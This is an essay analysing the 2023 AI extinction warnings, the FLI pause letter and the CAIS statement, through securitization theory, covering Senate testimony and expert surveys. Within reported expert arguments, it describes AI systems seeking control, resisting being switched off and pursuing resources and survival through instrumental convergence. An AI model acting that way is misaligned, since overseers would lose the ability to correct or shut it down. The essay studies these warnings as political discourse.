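# Securitizing Actors and Audiences in the AI Risk Warnings of 2023

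## What securitization means and what happened in 2023

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures beyond normal politics. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the late 1980s, mostly to study migration, terrorism, climate change and similar issues. Advanced artificial intelligence became a new subject for it between March and November 2023, when scientists, company heads, a British prime minister, US officials and the UN Secretary-General all described the technology as a danger to humanity or to security. When someone declares AI a threat to humanity, what must happen for that declaration to change politics?

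Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard general account of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They were colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. At the time, scholars were arguing over whether security should cover only armies and war or also poverty, migration or the environment. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* describes Wæver's worry that the wider definition would expand to cover the whole political agenda. He proposed studying how any issue comes to be a security issue.

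### How an issue becomes a security issue

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a scale. Governments do not deal with issues at one end. Issues in the middle belong to ordinary politics, where legislatures debate, agencies spend money and opponents object. Leaders treat issues at the far end as matters of survival and claim the right to set ordinary rules aside. An issue's place on the scale does not necessarily depend on how much harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this with terrorism and road accidents. About 42,000 people died on US roads in 2001 and just under 3,000 died in the attacks of 11 September, but terrorism moved beyond ordinary politics while road safety remained there.

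The American response to those attacks illustrates the theory's main terms. On 20 September 2001 President George W. Bush told Congress that the terrorists killed "to disrupt and end a way of life". His statement was a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as a promise or a declaration. The term goes back to the philosopher John L. Austin, who pointed out that a person saying "I do" at a wedding is entering a marriage rather than describing one. Wæver argued that talk of security works in the same way. A leader who calls something a threat to survival places it among the problems that states tend to fight with every means they have. Wæver called this partly a threat and partly a promise, since the leader has staked more on dealing with the problem.

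A speech act like this is called a securitizing move. It claims that something faces a threat to its existence and that exceptional action is needed. The securitizing actor is the person or body making the claim, in this case Bush. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger and deserves to survive, here the United States and its way of life. Referent objects are usually states, but they can also be religions, industries or animal species.

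A securitizing move succeeds if an audience, meaning the people the actor must persuade, accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional measures. These are actions that ordinary political procedure would not permit or would not normally consider. Scholars disagree about who belongs to the audience and how to recognize acceptance, but Congress was clearly one audience in 2001. That October, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act by large majorities. The act expanded the government's surveillance powers, which was an exceptional measure.

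*Analyzing Greenland in Arctic Security*, the introduction to a 2024 volume that Wæver co-edited, lists secrecy, surveillance, border closings, violent force and the suspension of democratic debate as typical exceptional measures in liberal states. Every state already uses some of these, so the test is whether the actor's appeal to threat and necessity has made possible something that would otherwise have been out of reach. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the 1998 book's threshold, which is that the claim must gain enough resonance to give leaders a platform for justifying emergency measures. On that reading, a government could win permission for such measures, never use it, and still have securitized the issue. Elsewhere, the 1998 book sets a stricter test by listing emergency action itself among the components of a successful securitization.

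The 1998 book has one more role, the functional actor, which is a person or body that affects the process without making the security claim itself. Its military examples include armies, defence bureaucracies and the arms industry. This is the least developed part of the theory. According to *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Buzan said in a 2018 email that he and his colleagues had pulled the term "out of the air". The article also shows that most of the book's examples fit other roles just as well. An arms maker that warns a government about an enemy is asking for securitization, and a polluting company may be the source of the threat. The article proposes keeping the label for those who endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of others, as the American Civil Liberties Union did when it campaigned against the PATRIOT Act. In the looser, original sense, someone who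 pays for or organizes a public warning would also count, as long as others make the warning itself.

Securitization can also be reversed. Desecuritization returns an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. People may stop talking about the issue as a threat, or someone may argue openly that it isn't one. Most commonly, according to *Analyzing Greenland in Arctic Security*, a newer and more compelling danger displaces it on the security agenda, often with little notice. The Copenhagen School generally welcomes desecuritization because emergency politics leaves less room for argument and accountability. Some critics reply that a few problems, climate change above all, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment.

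### What helps a move succeed

Austin observed that words perform their action only under suitable conditions. For example, a wedding vow does not marry a couple if one of them is already married. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three similar "facilitating conditions" for security claims. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists them as the form of the claim, the speaker's standing with the audience, and the features of the threat.

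A securitizing claim has to take a form that securitization theorists call the grammar of security. The speaker says that survival is at stake, that the matter takes priority over others and that delay will be fatal. The complete story also includes a point of no return and a possible way out.

Standing concerns the relationship between speaker and audience. Presidents, ministers and generals start with an advantage because the public already accepts that they speak on security matters. But the political scientist Juha Vuori argued in 2008 that people without official authority can also use the language of security if they have enough social standing, often to get an issue onto decision-makers' agendas. They are then making a request, and its success depends on whether someone with power takes it up. Powerful speakers also run a risk, since a president who declares an emergency and finds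 no support loses some authority.

The nature of the threat can make the speaker's task easier or harder. Tanks massing at a border need little explanation because audiences have long associated them with danger, but a speaker warning of an unprecedented threat has less to point to. In September 2001, Bush had a president's authority and an attack that the country had just watched on television, so his case was about as favourable as a securitizing actor could hope for.

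Stritzel thinks the Copenhagen School never settled how much words can achieve by themselves. In some passages, Wæver suggests that a successful speech act can itself create the speaker's authority. In others, he treats the words as dependent on authority the speaker already has. Stritzel sides with the second view and argues that analysts should study the setting that gives both the speaker and the words their power. On his view, a close reading of a warning could never explain by itself why an audience listened.

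None of these conditions requires the threat to be real. Austin judged utterances such as promises, which are not true or false in the way a weather report is, by whether they worked. Securitization theorists likewise study what a security claim does and leave its accuracy to others. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open their review with Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, a claim that proved false but still helped to start a war. A true warning can also fail to persuade anyone. Calling a statement a securitizing move therefore does not criticize the person who made it, and an audience's acceptance of the statement is not evidence that the danger exists.

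### Humanity as a referent object

The 1998 theory dealt mainly with states and nations. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended it to macrosecuritizations, which operate on a scale above the state and have a referent object such as humanity or a civilization. The rules for making the claim stay the same, but a successful macrosecuritization can also organize smaller security issues beneath it. During the Cold War, the struggle between East and West gave governments a common frame for separate conflicts across the world and kept relations among allies peaceful. Buzan and Wæver compare cases by the level of the referent object, the number of other security issues the macrosecuritization organizes, and the degree of support.

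Humanity is an unusual referent object, partly because it has no obvious audience. States and nations easily come to see each other as threats, and each has a government and a public that a speaker can address. Buzan and Wæver note that audiences are much harder to find for claims made at the level of the whole international system. Humanity has no legislature or electorate, so anyone who speaks on its behalf must in practice persuade national governments and publics, which have their own interests and rivals.

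Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that speaking of a single "humanity" hides large differences in who creates extreme dangers and who is exposed to them. They fear that a small security elite could present its own interests as those of the species. They add that dangers on this scale often look more like risks than threats. A threat is a direct and looming cause of harm, while a risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible. Threats invite emergency action, whereas governments usually meet risks with precaution, preparation and regulation, which fit within ordinary politics. The climate activist Greta Thunberg attacked this way of thinking at the UN in 2019, telling leaders that "a 50% risk is simply not acceptable to us".

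*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that such attempts have so far succeeded for neither nuclear weapons nor climate change. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb as a cautionary case. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had built their defences around the bomb and it had become hard to give up.

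Other scholars would judge the climate case differently. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, writing on Greenland's ice sheet in the 2024 volume, treat climate change as a macrosecuritization that is still under way and already has political force, even though no single moment settled the matter. Much of the difference comes from how success is defined. Climate change falls short if success requires exceptional measures, but the case for success is stronger if it means that a danger to the planet now shapes how people think about many smaller dangers.

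Speakers have named more than one referent object in the case of AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 speech acts from government agencies, technical and scientific organizations and the media, finds a tension between claims about national security and claims about humanity. It also finds language about threats from concrete adversaries alongside language about risk that leads to ordinary regulation.

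### March to November 2023

The main warnings and official responses of 2023 came in this order:

- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, issued an open letter under this date asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model; newspapers reported it a week later.
- **1 May:** *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
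- **4 May:** US Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.
- **24 May:** British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
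- **18 July:** The UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI, with Britain in the chair.
- **30 October:** President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.
- **1–2 November:** The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

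## The two open letters as security speech acts

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had 27,565 signatures by early May. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, appeared on 30 May with more than 350. A securitizing move presents an existential threat and calls for exceptional action. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* makes a clear call for such action but is rather hedged about the threat, while *Statement on AI Risk* presents the threat with almost no call for exceptional action.

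### The pause letter

The pause letter begins by asserting that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It describes laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including the builders, can understand, predict or reliably control. But it raises the possible harms as four questions, each beginning "Should we", about propaganda, the automation of all jobs, the development of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilization.

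A question like "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" presupposes the risk and leaves only the choice of whether to take it. The answer is obvious, and signatories did not have to take a view on how likely the loss was or how it would happen. This was useful in a letter signed by so many people. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), dated 31 March, the organizers conceded that some signatories did not agree with all of it.

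The questions also mix two existential dangers with two that are not. Propaganda and mass unemployment could do great harm, but they would not end humanity. The letter's first footnote is similarly mixed, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about machines that far outstrip human beings, and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The referent object also shifts, from "society and humanity" to "our civilization" and, in a parenthesis near the end, to democracy.

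"Pause Giant AI Experiments" was much firmer on urgency. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, agreed with it and added: "That point is now."

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's other demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

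Most of that longer list is ordinary regulation. It is harder to say whether the pause itself is an exceptional measure. A voluntary pause by companies breaks no political rule. A government moratorium on an otherwise lawful kind of research, across a whole industry and before anyone has shown a specific harm, comes much closer to being exceptional. Yet the letter presents the pause as normal. It says that society has already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. It also describes the proposal as "merely a stepping back" from one dangerous race, with the rest of AI development free to continue. The letter thus defends a moratorium as something societies already know how to do, rather than claiming the right to set ordinary rules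 aside, as Wæver's securitizing actor does.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" has every element of the grammar of security: a threat to survival, a need to act at once, a race that may soon be impossible to stop, and a way out. The way out is a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no questions and no references to jobs or propaganda. Extinction is an existential threat in the fullest sense, and although the sentence does not specify whose extinction, readers almost certainly took it to mean humanity's.

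The statement is less urgent than it first seems. It names a priority without setting a date, and the word "alongside" makes AI one priority among several, whereas a securitizing actor would normally put the issue ahead of others. Most of the urgency it does convey comes from the comparison with nuclear war.

The organizers deliberately proposed no measures in the sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). He thought such a list would have diluted the message. He hoped that a short text would unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular risks and what to do.

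The extinction statement has no addressee either, and people have described its audience differently. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a critical review of research on existential risk from AI, reads the statement as an appeal to global leaders. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks spoke of the AI industry and governments around the world.

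| Part of the move | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Profound risks", then four questions, two of them about existential dangers | Extinction |
| Referent object | Society, humanity, civilization, democracy | Humanity, by implication |
| Urgency | An immediate start, because a race is out of control | A "global priority" with no date |
| Measure | A pause of at least six months, with a government moratorium as fallback | None |
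| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody named |

### Is the statement a complete move?

Mónica Ulloa Ruiz and Guillem Bas Graells argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that the Center for AI Safety's statement is a security speech act, because it presents AI as an existential threat, calls for urgent action and goes beyond conventional risk management. Much of this argument rests on the statement's comparison with nuclear war. Governments have long treated that danger as exceptional, so a speaker who puts AI in the same class may not need to say what should follow. The looser of the two tests in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) also supports their case. It requires only that a claim give leaders a platform for justifying emergency measures, and a president could cite this statement in support of almost any measure.

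But a government could also comply with the statement within ordinary politics, by paying for some research and opening a new office. Even a legislature that endorsed it word for word would not have authorized any exceptional measure. Hendrycks went a little further in the press release, where he called for guardrails, new institutions and the same level of effort that the world had put into nuclear risks, but the signatories had signed only the statement.

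Perhaps the statement was an attempt to get the issue onto the agenda. *How to Do Security with Words* (Vuori, 2011) breaks securitizing speech into smaller speech acts and finds five varieties, which differ in the speaker's aim. Wæver's original theory describes leaders who want legitimacy for something they are about to do. They claim that a threat exists, warn of what will happen if nobody acts, and request acceptance of their plans. People without the power to act can try to get an issue onto the agenda by making the same claim and warning, then urging, suggesting or proposing that someone else act. The other three varieties serve to deter opponents, to control people and to justify what a government has already done.

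Vuori's example of agenda-raising is a statement that a committee of atomic scientists under Albert Einstein published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947. The scientists claimed that atomic bombs would become cheap and plentiful, that there was no military defence against them and that other nations could work out how to build them. They warned that a war would destroy civilization, then urged international control of atomic energy and, eventually, the abolition of war. They could not enact these measures themselves, so they had to persuade people who could.

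The pause letter follows this pattern closely. It claims that laboratories are racing to build systems they cannot control, warns of the consequences (mostly in the form of questions) and urges a pause. Rachel Bronson, the president of the *Bulletin*, signed it. The extinction statement fits the pattern less well because it names no remedy. Its organizers plainly wanted to put the subject on the agenda. The Center's introduction says the statement should "open up discussion" and create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people regard as acceptable to discuss or propose. Einstein's committee also wanted to put its subject on the agenda, but it still named a remedy.

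One of Vuori's conditions is that someone who urges an action must believe the listener can carry it out. The pause letter meets this condition because laboratories could stop a training run and governments could forbid one. The extinction statement does not clearly meet it, because no person or body can make something a global priority alone and the statement has no addressee who is asked to start.

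That leaves the possibility that the signatories were asking others to make the move for them, supplying the threat and a list of impressive names and leaving people in office to add the measure. Something like this happened in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the risk of extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues point out. But this reading fits some signatories less well, because they were already proposing measures themselves. A week before the statement, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had called for an international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy, and Altman had also supported government licences for the makers of the most capable models.

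The two halves of a securitizing move, the threat and the remedy, may have been in different documents. Vuori (2025) argues in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* that a single utterance seldom changes an issue's status by itself. It can do so where the procedure is strongly codified, as with a declaration of war, but the change usually takes many speech acts by several people. On this view, the extinction statement supplied the threat, while the remedies were scattered among blog posts, testimony and the pause letter. The statement is best described as agenda-raising that stops before the last step. Separating the threat from the remedy weakens the move because each listener can accept the threat and choose a different remedy, or none.

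### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included the statement among the 25 texts they studied about AI in the United States. The press texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages in each text using a set of 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", some drawn from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

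They used the counts to separate threat language from risk language, much as Hobson and Corry separate a looming cause of harm from a condition that makes later harm possible. In their scheme, adapted from research on climate policy, threat language often points to an identifiable enemy, while risk language supports safety margins and better management. A third category, the language of ordinary politics, treats the issue as one good to trade off against others.

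Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the use of risk language "risk-based securitization". This stretches the term "securitization", because they say the risk-based texts neither invoke an existential threat nor call for exceptional measures. Under the stricter definition from 1998, such texts are regulation that uses security vocabulary.

The researchers found much more risk language than threat language, applying the code "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. They applied the code "regulation" 457 times, and it overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. Most passages about regulation therefore carried neither code, and those that did usually carried "risk".

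Government texts varied with the institution that produced them. The sharpest contrast is between President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings in the order and 3.34% in the commission's report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67%. The commission also had a clear adversary, China, to which the researchers counted 696 references. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security had an even higher share of "militarization", at 43.7%. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department text from September 2024, had almost no security language.

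Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's mandate explains much of this, because a national security commission will look for enemies and a White House drafting rules for agencies will focus on what it can manage. They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-heavy documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-heavy ones from Biden's. They leave the matter open. Their main comparison cannot settle it, because the order and the commission's report differ in author, president and purpose, and were published four years apart, with ChatGPT released in between. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, leaned towards risk language, which is weak evidence against the political explanation.

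Newer work also supports the importance of risk in American policy. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near each other in official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. In the American texts, "risk" had more connections than any other term, and the words most closely tied to "safety" were the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability". This confirmation is only partly independent, because their collection also includes the 2023 executive order.

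The technical organizations mostly named humanity as the referent object. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found this in three statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists. The participants warned of catastrophic risks to humanity and called for international governance. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a 2024 essay that the United States had to protect the free world against rivals such as China, and the conservative policy programme Project 2025 contained a similar argument. Even some articles that rejected talk of extinction treated humanity as the thing to protect, but from smaller dangers.

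Among the technical texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the scientists' three statements as risk-based and the extinction statement as threat-based, which is debatable. The extinction statement identifies no enemy and does not use the word "threat", while "risk" or "risks" occurs twice and the opening verb, "mitigating", comes from risk management. The scientists also wrote of existential risks to humanity, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put their statements in the milder category because the scientists proposed ways to govern AI. The Center's signatories proposed nothing, so their statement was classed with demands for exceptional action. Its vocabulary alone would probably make it risk language, but the prospect of everyone dying supports the threat-based classification.

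Their references do not include the pause letter. By their criteria, it would mix threat language, in the demand for an immediate halt, with risk language, in the passages on audits, oversight and systems whose "risks will be manageable".

### What coding cannot show about acceptance

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their percentages cannot show how common security language was in government as a whole. The percentages also measure how much of a document deals with a subject, which may not match the subject's importance, since one sentence about extinction can matter more than many pages about procurement.

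The researchers coded the speakers, but acceptance happens in the audience. In speech act theory, a person who shouts "The ice is thin!" has warned the skaters whether or not they listen, but has persuaded them only if they do. In his 2025 article, Vuori argues that researchers can infer from an utterance what kind of act the speaker performed, but not how it affected the audience. Coding can therefore support the judgement that the pause letter is a securitizing move, but it cannot show whether the letter changed any legislator's mind.

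Guo and Zhang build their research puzzle on the premise that AI "has been successfully securitised across major jurisdictions", but they measure the wording of policy documents. Coding the audience's own texts would be better evidence of acceptance, though still limited. Von der Leyen gave the warning the standing of her office by repeating it in her speech, but whether she also accepted that the danger justified exceptional measures depends on what she was prepared to do about it.

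Vuori argues that securitization alters the rights and duties that people recognize around an issue. He rejects changed behaviour as a test of success, so even a change in policy would not be conclusive. Applying his account to the pause letter would mean finding out whether anyone came to believe that a government may order a company to stop training a model.

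## Scientists and the authority of expertise

Almost nobody who heard the warnings of 2023 could check them. A senator can check a claim about road deaths against statistics, but there are no statistics on a takeover by machines that nobody has built. Bareis and colleagues write that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Listeners who can't check a claim have little choice but to judge the speaker. The scientists who warned about AI relied heavily on epistemic authority, which is the standing to be believed because of what one is thought to know.

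The political scientist Trine Villumsen Berling, in *Science and Securitization* (2011), describes three ways science enters a security claim. It can give the speaker authority, supply facts for others to use, or make a matter look objectively settled and so beyond political argument. The scientists warning about AI in 2023 had plenty of authority, but they had few facts about machines that escape human control, and the matter was not settled.

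The nearest precedent is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. *A Timely Prophet?* (Vuori 2010) treats the clock's resets as securitizing and desecuritizing moves with a global referent object. The Bulletin moved the hands back to 17 minutes before midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended. In January 2026 it set them at 85 seconds, the closest ever, and Lerner (2026) reports that AI was among the threats it cited. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, asked 404 Media whether a plain statement by scientists would have the same global reach. The extinction statement of May 2023 was a statement of this kind, and it made news around the world because of who signed it.

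Like some of the atomic scientists, the AI scientists could say that they had helped to build the thing they feared. But the atomic scientists had a large advantage, because their audience knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and the AI scientists had no comparable disaster to cite.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He had also been right about them when most of his field was wrong. On WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the *New Yorker* editor Joshua Rothman said Hinton was important because he had kept working on the technology when nobody thought it would succeed. That history gives listeners a reason to think he may be right again.

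Hinton told *The New York Times*, in remarks DW also carried, that he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. Two days after the interview appeared, he told a technology conference that he was "sounding the alarm". Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports his reasoning that someone will sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that a capable system will work out that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. He offered no solution equal to the problem. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing. WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* adds one suggestion, a treaty on weaponized AI modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

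Hinton's change of mind probably added as much to his credibility as his prize did. Listeners tend to believe a scientist who says that his life's work may be dangerous, because he is speaking against his own interest. Leaving Google removed another reason for doubt. According to TechPowerUp (2023), he told the BBC that the good things he had to say about Google would be more credible if he did not work there. He denied that he had left to criticize the company, although *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives that as his main reason. He also said that at 75 it was time to retire. The Decoder (2023) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House had all contacted him within days.

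Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside the head of Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio said that he had once expected human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He worried about deliberate misuse, accidents and loss of control. He explained loss of control by comparing setting a goal for an AI system to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so the other party can follow its letter while defeating its purpose. A system pursuing a badly specified goal might also infer that it must not be switched off. Bengio conceded "a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks" but said that their size made him lean towards prudence.

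Most of Bengio's proposals, such as licences and audits, were ordinary regulation. But he also wanted secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to develop countermeasures against rogue AI, some of them classified. Secrecy is a typical exceptional measure, so this proposal came closer to a full securitizing move than the extinction statement he had signed.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) cites over 40 years in the field and a decade of research on how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. His warning of catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction" did not reflect a change of mind. In person, he told the senators that Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, and he compared the world's response to answering an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply. He asked for a kill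 switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and for the power to remove dangerous systems from the market.

The official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how two senators responded to these credentials. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, welcomed "three true experts", called their views "objective, fact-based" and apologized for not having time to list all of Bengio's awards. He also repeated the warning about extinction in his own words. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was respectful too and thanked the witnesses, but he ranked the dangers differently. His priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and his nightmare was a world run by a few corporations.

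### Building AI and predicting what it will do

The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on two technical claims, that AI systems will surpass people in most kinds of thinking and that engineers do not know how to give them reliably safe goals. It also depends on a social claim, that companies, governments and armies will fail to stop such systems in time. Experience of building neural networks is directly relevant to the technical claims but much less relevant to the social one.

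At the hearing, for example, when Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, Bengio said he did not know how to fix one problem, the cheap adaptation of published models for trolling and fakery. He later proposed limiting social media accounts to people who had identified themselves, ideally in person. Russell recommended learning from auditors, notaries and property registries. These may be good ideas, but nothing in computer science shows whether they would work. Blumenthal took the answers as a powerful argument for a single oversight body.

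Even within their own field, the pioneers had poor records as forecasters. Hinton and Bengio both said that recent progress had surprised them. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was roughly right about the technology, since the software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. This is what one would expect if technical knowledge does not carry over to predicting a technology's effects on society.

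A forecasting tournament offers a more systematic test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reported that the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasion, barely changed either group's estimates. Nobody can yet score those forecasts, but the institute later checked some shorter-term ones. Both groups had been much too cautious about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given about a 9% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters about 2%, but AI systems did it that year.

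The expertise of the people who build AI systems deserves weight, mostly on how fast those systems will improve. It is good evidence that loss of control is a real technical problem, but weak evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Russell's position is somewhat stronger than Hinton's because Russell had studied how to control AI, but he too had to guess how governments would behave.

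In his written testimony, Russell recalled that in 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal repeated the story as a lesson about underestimating human ingenuity. But Rutherford was the leading nuclear physicist of his day, so the story is also a warning against trusting eminent scientists' predictions about their own field, whether they predict disaster or rule it out.

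### How divided the experts were

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that people were projecting human nature onto machines, since intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers would not build a system they found unsafe. Yet Bengio told the Senate that LeCun shared his shortened timeline for human-level AI. If so, they disagreed more about how powerful machines and their makers would behave than about how soon the machines would arrive, and their shared expertise helps least with the question of behaviour.

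Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said that he could not see how AI posed a meaningful risk of extinction. In June 2023 he discussed it with Hinton, and they agreed publicly that AI scientists needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had, to shape good policy. No consensus followed, and by October the two men were arguing about motives. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring in rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that this theory did not fit his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat.

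The largest survey of the field took place that October. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), invited everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none of the answers is an estimate of extinction alone.

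| What the question gave as the cause | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The third cause is a special case of the first, so its probability should be lower, but respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

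The answers to another pair of questions show how unreliable the forecasts were. The surveyed researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but they put the same odds on machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues caution that AI experts are not known to be skilled forecasters. The 85% who did not respond may also have been more or less worried than those who did.

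Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on the arguments for existential risk as well as the conclusion. The experts fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea at the core of Hinton's warning that a system with almost any goal will seek resources and its own survival. The sample is small, but it suggests that some experts who dismissed the risk, and perhaps some who worried about it, had not encountered the main argument.

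### Is a modest probability enough?

Both sceptics and supporters of the warnings can cite the surveys. A sceptic can say that the typical researcher thinks extinction unlikely. A supporter can answer that nobody would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, and that even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The supporter's argument seems right as far as it goes. It does not require a consensus, and it holds even if the exact figure is quite uncertain. LeCun and Ng could defeat it only by showing that the probability was close to zero, and they had no better way of measuring it than Hinton did.

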